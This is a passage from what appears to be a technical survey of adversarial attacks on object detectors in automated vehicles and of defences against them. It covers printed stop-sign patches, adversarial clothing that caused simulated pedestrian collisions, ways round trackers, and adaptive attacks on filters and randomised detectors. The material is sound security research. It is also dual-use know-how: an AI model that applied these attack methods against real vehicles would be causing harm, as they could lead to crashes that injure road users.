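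An attacker can use a printed pattern without access to the vehicle, but the pattern's size in the image changes as the vehicle approaches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. Each pixel at 30 metres therefore averages a block of about 6 by 6 pixels from the closer view. If the noise shifts each pixel in that block independently by 8 levels up or down, the average change is typically only 8/6 ≈ 1.3 levels.

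Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this effect defeats printed attacks. They computed noise against a YOLO detector for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the signs on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. YOLO detected the following shares of the signs:

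| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, which penalises the size of the noise | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres, but none of the attacks had a clear effect at 1.5 metres. The FGSM noise changed pixel values by 51 levels, more than six times the common limit of 8, and Lu and colleagues found that smaller changes worked even less well.

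They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it while the detector processed two frames a second. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the others. They concluded that a vehicle could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

Lu and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the noise to suppress. The attack also lowered all of YOLO's outputs instead of targeting the stop-sign score, which they acknowledge was not ideal. Most importantly, they optimised each pattern for a single view, so the process did not favour noise that works at other distances.

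One of Lu and colleagues' own results suggests that distance need not weaken an attack. FGSM noise computed against a traffic-sign classifier had a coarser pattern, and it lowered the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

### ShapeShifter

The answer came within a year. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, included the changing view in the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many simulated views. Leaving out the step that keeps pixel values in range, they minimise

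$$\mathbb{E}_{b,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_i\big(M_t(b,x'),\,y'\big)\right]+c\,\|x'-x_o\|_2^2$$

Here x′ is the altered sign and x<sub>o</sub> the original. M<sub>t</sub> shifts, rotates or resizes the altered sign at random and pastes it onto a background photograph b. L<sub>i</sub> is low when Faster R-CNN assigns the attacker's chosen class y′ to region proposal i, and the sum covers all m proposals. Because the sign's size varies, a pattern that works at only one size does badly on average. The constant c controls how closely the sign must resemble the original, but nothing caps the change to any pixel. Chen and colleagues altered only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering.

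They set a printed sign beside a real one in a car park and filmed both from a car that approached at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 60 metres away. These are the results for the printed signs:

| Pattern optimised to look like | Frames | Stop sign | Another object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| A sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

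Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. Against these patterns, a majority vote over frames would have failed.

This settled the dispute for large, visible changes, but not for faint ones. Chen and colleagues call their perturbations overt and expect people to notice them. They also printed weaker versions, with a larger c, and photographed both kinds indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The strong "person" pattern caused an error in 93% of the photographs and the weaker one in only 13%. Because the weaker patterns did so poorly, Chen and colleagues reported drive-by results only for the strong ones. Noise limited to 8 levels would probably do worse still, and a printed sign cannot alter the road, sky and other vehicles as image-wide noise does.

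The attack also depended on knowing the detector. The pattern designed to cause any error hid the sign completely during the drive, but six of seven other detectors, including a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs.

*REAP* (2023) also found that existing patch attacks, which had a success rate near 100% on simpler benchmarks, failed on most images in a realistic benchmark. The detectors tested included Faster R-CNN.

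### Detectors trained for driving

Many attack studies use publicly available models trained on everyday photographs. A manufacturer would be unlikely to install these models unchanged. *CATI* (2026) provides two versions of YOLO trained for use in vehicles, one to detect objects on the road and one to detect traffic signs. Several attacks fooled commonly available versions of YOLO but not these two.

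This suggests that results on a standard YOLO can overstate the danger to a vehicle. But training on road images alone does not protect a detector from an attacker who has its weights. Optimised noise caused serious errors both in the YOLOv8s that Xu and colleagues had trained on driving images and in OpenPilot's network. CATI's result is stronger evidence of robustness if the failed attacks had full access to the two driving models. If the attacker computed them on ordinary YOLO models, their failure shows mainly that they did not transfer.

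### Precision and safe paths

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) measured how faint noise affects a vehicle's planned path. The attacks targeted DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, detectors that use a pair of cameras to place objects in three dimensions. The noise came from one to four steps of PGD and changed pixel values by at most 4 levels.

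The test used 600 street scenes from KITTI. In each scene, planning software used the detected objects to look for a path to a point 15 metres away, in the same lane or an adjacent one. The safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the software found a path and the vehicle hit nothing on it. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that led to a collision.

A single step of 0.4 levels lowered DSGN's average precision on the easiest objects from 70.9 to 22.0, and three such steps brought it close to zero. The safe driving rate changed much less, even under the strongest attack, four steps of 1 level each:

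| Detector | Manoeuvre | Safe driving rate, clean | Safe driving rate, attacked | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | Left | 87.7% | 86.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| DSGN | Straight | 95.8% | 95.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| DSGN | Right | 83.0% | 79.7% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Left | 87.0% | 79.2% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Straight | 95.3% | 87.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
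| Stereo R-CNN | Right | 82.1% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 11.3% |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, collisions in the 600 scenes rose from about 17 to about 56 when the vehicle moved to the right with Stereo R-CNN. That result is less reassuring than their conclusion that precision and driving safety are decoupled.

Precision fell so far partly because the noise made the detectors report many objects that did not exist. Almost all of these false objects were beside the road, out of the vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues suspected that false objects were easier to create there because the roadside's texture is more varied than plain asphalt. When they replaced the roadside texture with road texture in example scenes, the false objects disappeared.

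The precision measure is also strict, because a detection counts as correct only if its three-dimensional box has an IoU above 0.7 with the true box. If noise moves the detected box of a 4-metre car by 0.8 metres along its length, the IoU drops to 3.2/4.8 ≈ 0.67 and the detection counts as an error, even though the automated vehicle could still avoid that car in many situations.

Small visible patches reduced Stereo R-CNN's driving safety much more than its detection accuracy. When the vehicle stayed in its lane and the patch was placed in the direction of travel, average precision on the easiest objects fell from 56.5 to 47.8, while the safe driving rate fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. In most of the additional failures, the planning software could not find a path because of false obstacles on the road. In the safe driving rate, this counts the same as a collision, although a vehicle without a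 path might stop. DSGN's safe driving rate did not change in the same test.

These results do not show that faint noise is harmless. The attack maximised the detector's full loss, which tends to create false objects, and Zhang and colleagues did not test noise designed to hide the vehicle or pedestrian directly ahead. Such noise might cause more collisions while reducing average precision less. The automated vehicle also planned only one path per scene, whereas a real vehicle keeps updating its path as new images arrive.

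### Tracking over many frames

A closed-loop test lets the vehicle move, so each decision affects what the camera records next. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran such tests in a simulator with software for tracking, planning and control. They printed stop signs with published adversarial patches and filmed them outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away. They then randomly deleted detections in the simulator, matching the rate at which the detector had missed the printed sign at each distance.

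None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the vehicle run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour, even though one attack on YOLOv2 had an average success rate of 71.2%. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because YOLOv2 also missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, averaged over the same distance ranges, and never detected it beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

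The tracker also protects the vehicle, because it keeps tracking an object through short gaps in detection. In one setting that Wang and colleagues took from Baidu's Apollo driving software, it starts to track an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any given six consecutive frames is 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance is 89%. For an attack to succeed, the tracker must also lose the sign while the vehicle can still stop. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance was about 15 metres, and one attack on YOLOv3 still left a detection rate of 90.4% between 15 and 20 metres.

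Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances where missing a sign matters. The new patch for YOLOv5 made the vehicle run the stop sign in 80% of the simulated drives at 30 miles per hour and in all of those at 35. The earlier failures also depended on the vehicle's settings. At 35 miles per hour, the original YOLOv5 patch never succeeded with hard braking. With gentle braking, it succeeded in 20% of drives with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

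The same approach worked on pedestrians. The table gives the share of simulated drives in which the vehicle hit a pedestrian wearing a shirt with an adversarial pattern, for the published pattern and the redesigned one:

| Speed | YOLOv3, published | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, published | YOLOv5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
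| 35 mph | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten drives. The comparison also does not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' normal errors may have contributed to the collisions. However, deleting detections at random probably makes the tracker look more effective than it is, because successive frames look alike and real misses tend to come in long runs.

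Tracking offers less protection when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The tracker has no record of this person and needs four consecutive detections to create one. If the detector has an independent 60% chance of missing the pedestrian in each frame, the chance of detection in any four given consecutive frames is 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%. The same rule helps against false detections, which must persist for four consecutive frames before the tracker accepts them as an object.

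These experiments used visible patches. Faint noise inserted into the camera feed could defeat the tracker in the same way, but only if it hid the object in nearly every frame at the critical distances. To do this in real time, an attacker would probably have to use a weaker, universal pattern.

*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested attacks on a real automated vehicle, a modified Audi Q5 that drove past printed patches aimed at its traffic-light detector. The vehicle combined YOLO's detections with information from earlier frames, the positions of the lights, and a map. Two variants of the attack failed, one that tried to force the false light's box into the right position and one that limited the green in the patch.

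Newer simulation work makes closed-loop tests of image noise easier. *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith) simulates FGSM in moving traffic scenes. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) offers an open-source tool for simulating attacks on a vehicle's perception and communications.

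### Lidar and radar

Lidar and radar send out their own signals and measure the reflections, so noise in a camera image doesn't change their readings. A pedestrian whom the camera's detector misses still reflects lidar pulses. Whether the vehicle brakes then depends on how it combines the data from its sensors.

Suppose the attacked camera detector misses a pedestrian in 95% of frames and the lidar detector misses the same pedestrian in 10%, independently of the camera. If the vehicle reacts to any object that either sensor reports, it misses the pedestrian in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of frames. If it reacts only to objects that both sensors report, it misses the pedestrian in 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 95.5% of frames. Requiring both reports works better against false objects, because the vehicle would not brake for an object that only the camera reports.

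An attacker can also target the lidar. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which adds false lidar signals that are consistent with the camera image. The attack compromised lidar-only and camera-lidar systems across six designs. It requires equipment that can interfere with the lidar, so it does not show that image noise alone would defeat such systems.

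## Robustness measures: training, filtering and cross-checking

A manufacturer can retrain a detector to resist noise, filter each camera image before detection, or check the detector's output against other information. Many of these measures work against noise that the attacker computed without knowing about them. An adaptive attack is a harder test because it takes the measure into account. The attacker computes new noise using the retrained detector's weights or, if there is a filter, computes the gradient through the filter and the detector together.

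### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial noise to the training images, so that the detector learns to give the right output despite the noise. As a formula, it is a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, with the same loss L and budget ε as before. The outer minimum is ordinary training, where E is the average over training images x and their labels y. No exact solution to the inner problem is available, so the training software approximates one by running a few steps of PGD on each batch of images. It adds the resulting noise to the images and updates the weights once. It has to compute new noise for every batch, because the noise that raised the loss most under the old weights may raise it little under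 the new ones.

This slows training. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used five PGD steps per batch, which made training take five times as long as usual. "Free" adversarial training updates both the noise and the weights with one backward pass, and runs 7 to 30 times faster than training with PGD. However, it requires the same loss for both updates. Pavlitskaya and colleagues could not use this method because they wanted to resist vanishing noise, which minimises the loss on an empty label list.

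The detector combines four frames taken half a second apart. The table gives the AP for versions of it that detect only cars. Both attacks are universal, and the patch covers about 1% of the image.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Patch | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | ordinary | 73.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| nuScenes | with patches | 74.0 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
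| nuScenes | with noise, 5/255 | 72.2 | 3.5 | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| KITTI | ordinary | 74.8 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| KITTI | with patches | 66.5 | 52.2 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| KITTI | with noise, 5/255 | 62.8 | 42.8 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| KITTI | with noise, 10/255 | 53.2 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

On nuScenes, universal noise at 5/255 cut the ordinary detector's AP from 73.2 to 9.0, while the noise-trained detector still reached 71.9. The noise-trained detector did almost as well when the noise limit was twice the one used in training. But the patch reduced its AP to 3.5, below the ordinary detector's 6.2. A patch changes a few pixels by much more than 5 levels, so the training did not cover it. Noise training did help against the patch on KITTI, so it does not always fail against patches. The nuScenes result still shows that a detector trained to resist one kind of attack can remain vulnerable to another.

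Noise training at 5/255 lowered clean accuracy by one point on nuScenes and twelve on KITTI. KITTI had only 3,689 training sequences, compared with about 52,000 for nuScenes, which may explain much of the difference.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed new patches against the trained detectors, as an adaptive test requires. However, universal noise is a fairly weak attack, and the detectors' near-perfect scores under it might drop under noise computed for each image.

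They also tried a less computationally demanding form of adversarial training that uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point. For nuScenes detectors of both cars and pedestrians, mAP under noise at 5/255 was 0.7 after ordinary training, 0.2 after one-step training and 25.8 after training with five PGD steps. The one-step detector may have learned to resist noise generated in a single step but not noise optimised over more steps.

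### Which part of the loss to train on

One-step training worked better for Choi and Tian (2022) in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They trained YOLOv4 to detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians on KITTI, after first measuring how much noise from each term of the loss lowered mAP. With the noise limited to 4 levels and ten PGD steps, the classification term lowered mAP by 2.6 points, the localisation term by 4.1, and the objectness term by 51.7, from 80.1 to 28.4. Earlier training methods had used only classification and localisation noise.

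Their main method computes three noise patterns for each image, one from each term, and keeps the pattern that raises the total loss most. It then trains on the clean image and the noisy one together. The next table gives mAP under the objectness attack on KITTI and on a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes:

| Noise used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
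| Localisation | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Classification | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Full loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |

Objectness noise gave the best result on KITTI by a clear margin. Localisation noise, which does little harm to an ordinary detector, still produced almost half as much gain. The choice of noise hardly mattered on the COCO subset.

The best KITTI score is still about 31 points below the ordinary detector's score on clean images. Choi and Tian do not report the trained detectors' accuracy on clean images, so any loss there is unknown. The objectness attack also produced many false detections in their example images, so the gain may come more from removing these than from recovering missed pedestrians.

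### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues compared training sets made with the four attacks from their benchmark. They fine-tuned detectors on attacked images from PASCAL VOC and then ran every attack on each detector. These are some of the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN, with CAA at ε = 30, EBAD at ε = 50 and OSFD noise computed on Faster R-CNN:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
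|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 3.4 | 65.7 |
| Clean images | 80.4 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| CAA | 76.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| EBAD | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| PhantomSponges | 78.1 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 7.9 | 75.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 74.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 |

The mixture does not have the best score in any column, but its lowest score is 62.1, whereas each detector trained on a single attack falls to 51.5 or less under at least one other attack. The result is similar for YOLOv3, whose lowest score is 64.8 after training on this mixture and 53.5 after training on OSFD alone. Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD changes classes and OSFD causes errors of any kind. Training on PhantomSponges, a single fixed pattern, gave the detector little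 protection against anything else.

Recall also improved. Under OSFD, the original Faster R-CNN found and correctly classified 24% of the objects, and the OSFD-trained version 82%. These figures cover all object classes in the test, so they do not show how many people the trained detector still missed.

Part of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself, not from the adversarial noise. The detectors were originally trained on COCO, and fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean VOC images alone raised its mAP under a weaker EBAD attack (ε = 10) from 22.0 to 48.7. Comparing an adversarially trained detector only with the original one therefore overstates the benefit of the noise.

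Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones recovered little accuracy and lost much robustness. With OSFD, reducing the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% raised Faster R-CNN's clean mAP from 74.5 to 77.8 and lowered its mAP under OSFD from 67.4 to 58.0. The recommendation is less clearly right for vehicles, because almost all the images they process are unattacked, and three points of clean mAP may be worth more than nine points under attack.

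These experiments also differ from the min-max formula because they use a fixed set of attacked images instead of computing new noise as the weights change. This is understandable given how long the noise takes to compute. At 44 seconds per image, OSFD needs about 60 hours to attack 5,000 images once, and repeating that for each of the 50 passes used to train YOLOv3 would take about four months on the same graphics card.

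Winter and colleagues also do not say whether they recomputed the test noise against the retrained weights. Some scores suggest that they did not. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under CAA at ε = 10, and noise optimised against a detector should not improve its accuracy. The results are good evidence that training protects against existing noise, but much weaker evidence that it protects against an attacker who has the new weights.

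### Training on blurred, noisy and foggy images

Training on degraded images replaces the maximum in the formula with an average. If T is a random degradation, such as blur or fog of random strength, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x),\theta,y)\big]$$

This is cheap, because the software draws T at random and needs no extra passes through the detector.

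The linear "pedestrian" score from the earlier comparison shows why this protects poorly against adversarial noise. Suppose training minimises the squared error between the score s = w·x + b and a target y. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ per value adds σ²‖w‖₂² to the average squared error. Adversarial noise with a budget of ε changes the error much more:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}(s+w\cdot\delta-y)^2=\big(|s-y|+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

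For the crop with 6,144 values and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, random noise with σ = 8/255 adds 0.015 to the squared error, assuming the score on the clean image is exactly right. Training with this noise should therefore barely change the weights. Adversarial noise with ε = 8/255 adds about 93, so adversarial training pushes these weights strongly towards zero, even if they carry useful information. This is one possible explanation for why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images.

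Training on adversarial noise protects against random noise better than the other way round. Since ‖w‖₂ is never larger than ‖w‖₁, limiting the effect of adversarial noise also limits the effect of random noise. In Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments, training on either type of noise helped against the other, though the gains against attacks probably hold only for noise generated before the retraining.

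Making the weights smaller does not help against fog, because fog shrinks the linear score by the same fraction whatever their size. The detector has to learn to recognise low-contrast shapes, and training on foggy images is a direct way to teach this. Tests by Michaelis and colleagues suggested that the benefit can also extend to conditions absent from the training images.

Training on simulated images cannot prepare a detector for effects that the filters leave out, such as reflections on a wet road. Dense simulated fog can also hide pedestrians whose labels remain in the training data, which could teach the detector to report pedestrians without visual evidence. Winter and colleagues leave open whether robustness from adversarial training carries over to other weather, lighting and sensors.

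### Denoising with an autoencoder

The manufacturer can add a filter without retraining the detector. One such filter is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The code is meant to be large enough to store the scene but too small to store the noise as well.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a very small autoencoder on 18,135 clean COCO images related to vehicles. They added noise to 999 other images, passed the noisy images through the autoencoder, and ran YOLOv5 on the results:

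| Images | mAP | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Noisy | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Noisy, then denoised | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered 0.6 of the 12.5 points of mAP lost to the noise. It made the results slightly worse at the strict IoU cut-off. Song and colleagues attribute this to a loss of fine detail.

The autoencoder's design may account for much of this. An image of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 colour values, but the autoencoder's code has 200 × 200 × 32 = 1,280,000. The code is larger than the image, so nothing forces the network to discard the noise. Training on clean images also rewarded the network only for copying its input accurately, so it will copy noise too. Song and colleagues suggest deeper networks and a training loss that compares the detector's internal features instead of pixels.

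The noise that the paper calls adversarial is Perlin noise, a procedural texture from computer graphics, with a maximum change of 30 levels. It was not optimised against YOLOv5. The experiment therefore tested, in effect, a general perturbation, and the small recovery is a poor sign even for that use. The paper also does not report how the autoencoder affects clean images, which it would process nearly all the time in a vehicle. An adaptive attacker could run PGD through the autoencoder and the detector without any special technique, because every layer of the autoencoder allows backpropagation.

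Other filters contain steps that block the gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can bypass this by applying the real filter in the forward pass and computing the backward pass as if the filter had left the image unchanged.

### Spectral decomposition

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used this technique in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* to test several filters and one of their own, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). ASD targets patches and printed clothing by blurring areas with unusually strong local contrast.

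ASD measures contrast with a wavelet transform. For a block of two by two pixels with grey values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the transform computes three differences:

$$h=\frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\qquad g=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

The strength of the pattern in the block is √(h² + v² + g²). A chequered block with values of 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a strength of 0.4. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the result exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the procedure on the block averages, for up to three levels, to find coarser patterns.

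The same arithmetic shows that this filter can have very little effect on faint noise. If noise changes each value by at most ε, its strength in a block is at most 2ε. For a budget of 8/255, this limit is 0.063, far below the threshold. At coarser levels, the limit and the threshold both double, so the comparison stays the same. On a plain surface, noise would have to exceed 21 intensity levels before ASD could react to it.

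Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the filter with a Faster R-CNN adversarially trained at 8/255. A patch needs more contrast to fool this detector, and the added contrast makes the patch easier for the filter to find. The table gives the AP for people under adaptive attacks. FD-JPEG is a filter based on JPEG compression. The last two attacks add faint noise.

| Attack | Adversarial training only | With FD-JPEG | With ASD |
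|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 89.9 | 96.1 |
| AdvPatch (patch on a board) | 55.5 | 52.6 | 88.0 |
| AdvTshirt (patch on a shirt) | 9.6 | 8.0 | 62.0 |
| AdvTexture (patterned clothes) | 29.1 | 26.0 | 70.1 |
| AdvCaT (camouflage clothes) | 39.6 | 39.2 | 54.6 |
| NumbOD (noise) | 93.3 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| LGP (noise) | 94.4 | 84.2 | 94.7 |

ASD improved results considerably against patches and clothing but barely changed them against noise, as expected from its threshold. Compression worsened the detector's results in every row, including on clean images.

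The noise results are encouraging for adversarial training. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN lost fewer than three points in this test, whereas NumbOD reduced an ordinary Faster R-CNN to almost zero on COCO. The tests are not equivalent, because this one involves a single class and photographs in which people are usually prominent. A vanishing attack with many PGD steps would be a useful further check.

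Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks on ASD. One computes the gradient through the filter, another penalises strong wavelet patterns, and the third restricts the patch to a range of greys too narrow to cross the threshold. The low-contrast patch was the most effective against ASD with an ordinary detector, reducing AP to 58.8. With the adversarially trained detector, AP never fell below 88.0 in this comparison. Most of the protection against adaptive attacks thus depends on combining the filter with adversarial training.

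The filter lowered mAP on clean COCO images from 37.4 to 34.9. The detector also has to run four times per image, once without filtering and once at each of three filtering depths, and ASD merges the four sets of boxes. The unfiltered pass helps detect small pedestrians whose outlines the filter might blur away, but merging also keeps any phantom object detected in that pass. The threshold responds to contrast from any source, so snowflakes or glare could also trigger blurring. ASD cannot restore contrast that fog has removed.

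### Detectors that change from frame to frame

White-box attacks rely on knowing the detector's weights. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such attacks harder by generating new weights while the vehicle drives. A generator network turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of an existing detector. For a layer with weight matrix Θ, the new weights are Θ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If Θ measures 256 by 256, it has 65,536 weights, but a change of rank 4 needs only 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers. This keeps the generator at about 10 million parameters for a small YOLO model, instead of 635 million.

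AdROD also scrambles the image that each generated detector receives. It uses the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels within every four-by-four block, and each detector learns to handle its own shuffle by training on clean images. A patch that fools one detector is then less likely to fool the next.

AdROD-I, one of AdROD's two modes, runs ten generated detectors on every frame and compares their objectness scores. If a patch hides a stop sign from some of the detectors, the scores might include 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, whereas an ordinary false detection might get 0.3 or 0.4 from all of them. AdROD-I accepts confident detections and also keeps the ten weak candidates whose scores disagree most. This takes about 13 times as long as running the original detector. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, the frame rate fell from 66.9 to 5.4 per second.

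AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object vanishes for three frames without first shrinking into the distance or leaving the view, AdROD-II starts generating detectors until one of them finds the object again. It ran at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and 13.9 during one.

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD-I on digital patches against several kinds of object. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, and includes a detector adversarially trained on patched stop signs for comparison:

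| Target and patch | No defence | Training on patched stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training protected the detection of stop signs as well as AdROD-I did, but it gave no real protection to the detection of people. AdROD-I worked on every kind of target and needed no examples of attacks, but it lowered mAP on clean images by about two points.

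Tests with printed patches gave mixed results. On a private road, AdROD-I reduced the average success rate of patches on a stop sign to 2.5%, and AdROD-II reduced it to 5.8%. In recordings from a third-party vehicle with a wider camera view, the patches succeeded 72% to 76% of the time without a defence and 22% to 35% with one. The same kind of patch succeeded against a Faster R-CNN 63.5% of the time without a defence and about 9% with AdROD-I. In a driving simulator, neither mode missed the patched sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed it because the tracker had too few frames to detect the loss.

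In the adaptive tests, Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. The attacker generated sample detectors and optimised one patch against them and the original detector together. The best such patch succeeded on 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed without considering the defence. A patch also optimised to reduce the disagreement between detectors succeeded less often.

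These results are less convincing because the attack weakened when the attacker used ten sample detectors instead of two. Success fell from 25.7% to 15.3% against AdROD-I and from 62.1% to 22.2% against the undefended detector. A patch fitted to more detectors should normally transfer better to new ones, so the drop suggests that the optimisation had become too hard for the chosen settings. An attacker with more time or a better search might do considerably better.

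Wu and colleagues exclude attackers who can change every pixel, so their tests provide little evidence about faint noise. The shuffling would probably disrupt noise computed on the original detector, as it did with DAG noise. An adaptive attacker could use noise that is uniform within each block of four by four pixels, because shuffling would leave it unchanged. The attacker could then choose only a sixteenth as many values. By the formula Fawzi and colleagues derived for classifiers, the noise would need to be about four times as large in the L2 norm, so the attack would be harder but still possible.

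### Disagreement between tasks, frames and sensors

AdROD compares several versions of one detector, but a vehicle can also compare different sources of information about the same scene. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* proposes checking the outputs of different perception tasks against each other. For example, if a segmentation network labels 1,200 pixels in front of the vehicle as "person" but the detector returns no box there, at least one of them is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down without knowing which.

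An adaptive attacker has to fool both networks in the same way, by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{seg}}(x+\delta)$$

The first term is low when the detector misses the person, and the second is low when the segmentation network labels the same pixels as road. The constant λ balances the two terms. Fooling both networks is harder than fooling one, but the noise that changed only SegFormer's "car" pixels shows that attackers can target segmentation selectively. If the networks share a backbone, as they often do to save computation, corrupted features will reach both.

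Adaptive attacks of this kind already exist against context checks. SCEME, which Winter and colleagues describe in their survey, learns which objects normally appear together and in what surroundings, and flags detections that do not fit. A later attack, ADC, produces noise that can make the detector miss, invent or relabel objects while keeping the scene consistent.

Checks between frames need little extra computation because the vehicle already tracks objects. AdROD-II shows that they are useful, but like any tracker, it can only register the loss of an object it has already detected. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that an attacker could fool their four-frame detector by altering only some of the frames, so feeding several frames into one network does not replace such a check.

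An attacker has more difficulty preventing lidar or radar from contradicting the camera, but the protection depends on how the vehicle combines the sensor data. Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining the data late in the network was more robust than combining it early, although the experiment used only 132 validation samples from KITTI.

All of these checks must raise very few false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a check that wrongly reports a problem in 0.1% of frames raises an alarm about every 33 seconds. Rain, darkness and dirt on the lens make disagreement more common, so a consistency check can also warn the vehicle that its camera has become unreliable, whatever the cause. However, it cannot distinguish an attack from bad weather, and AdROD-II would probably run its more computationally demanding mode more often at night.

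### Guarantees

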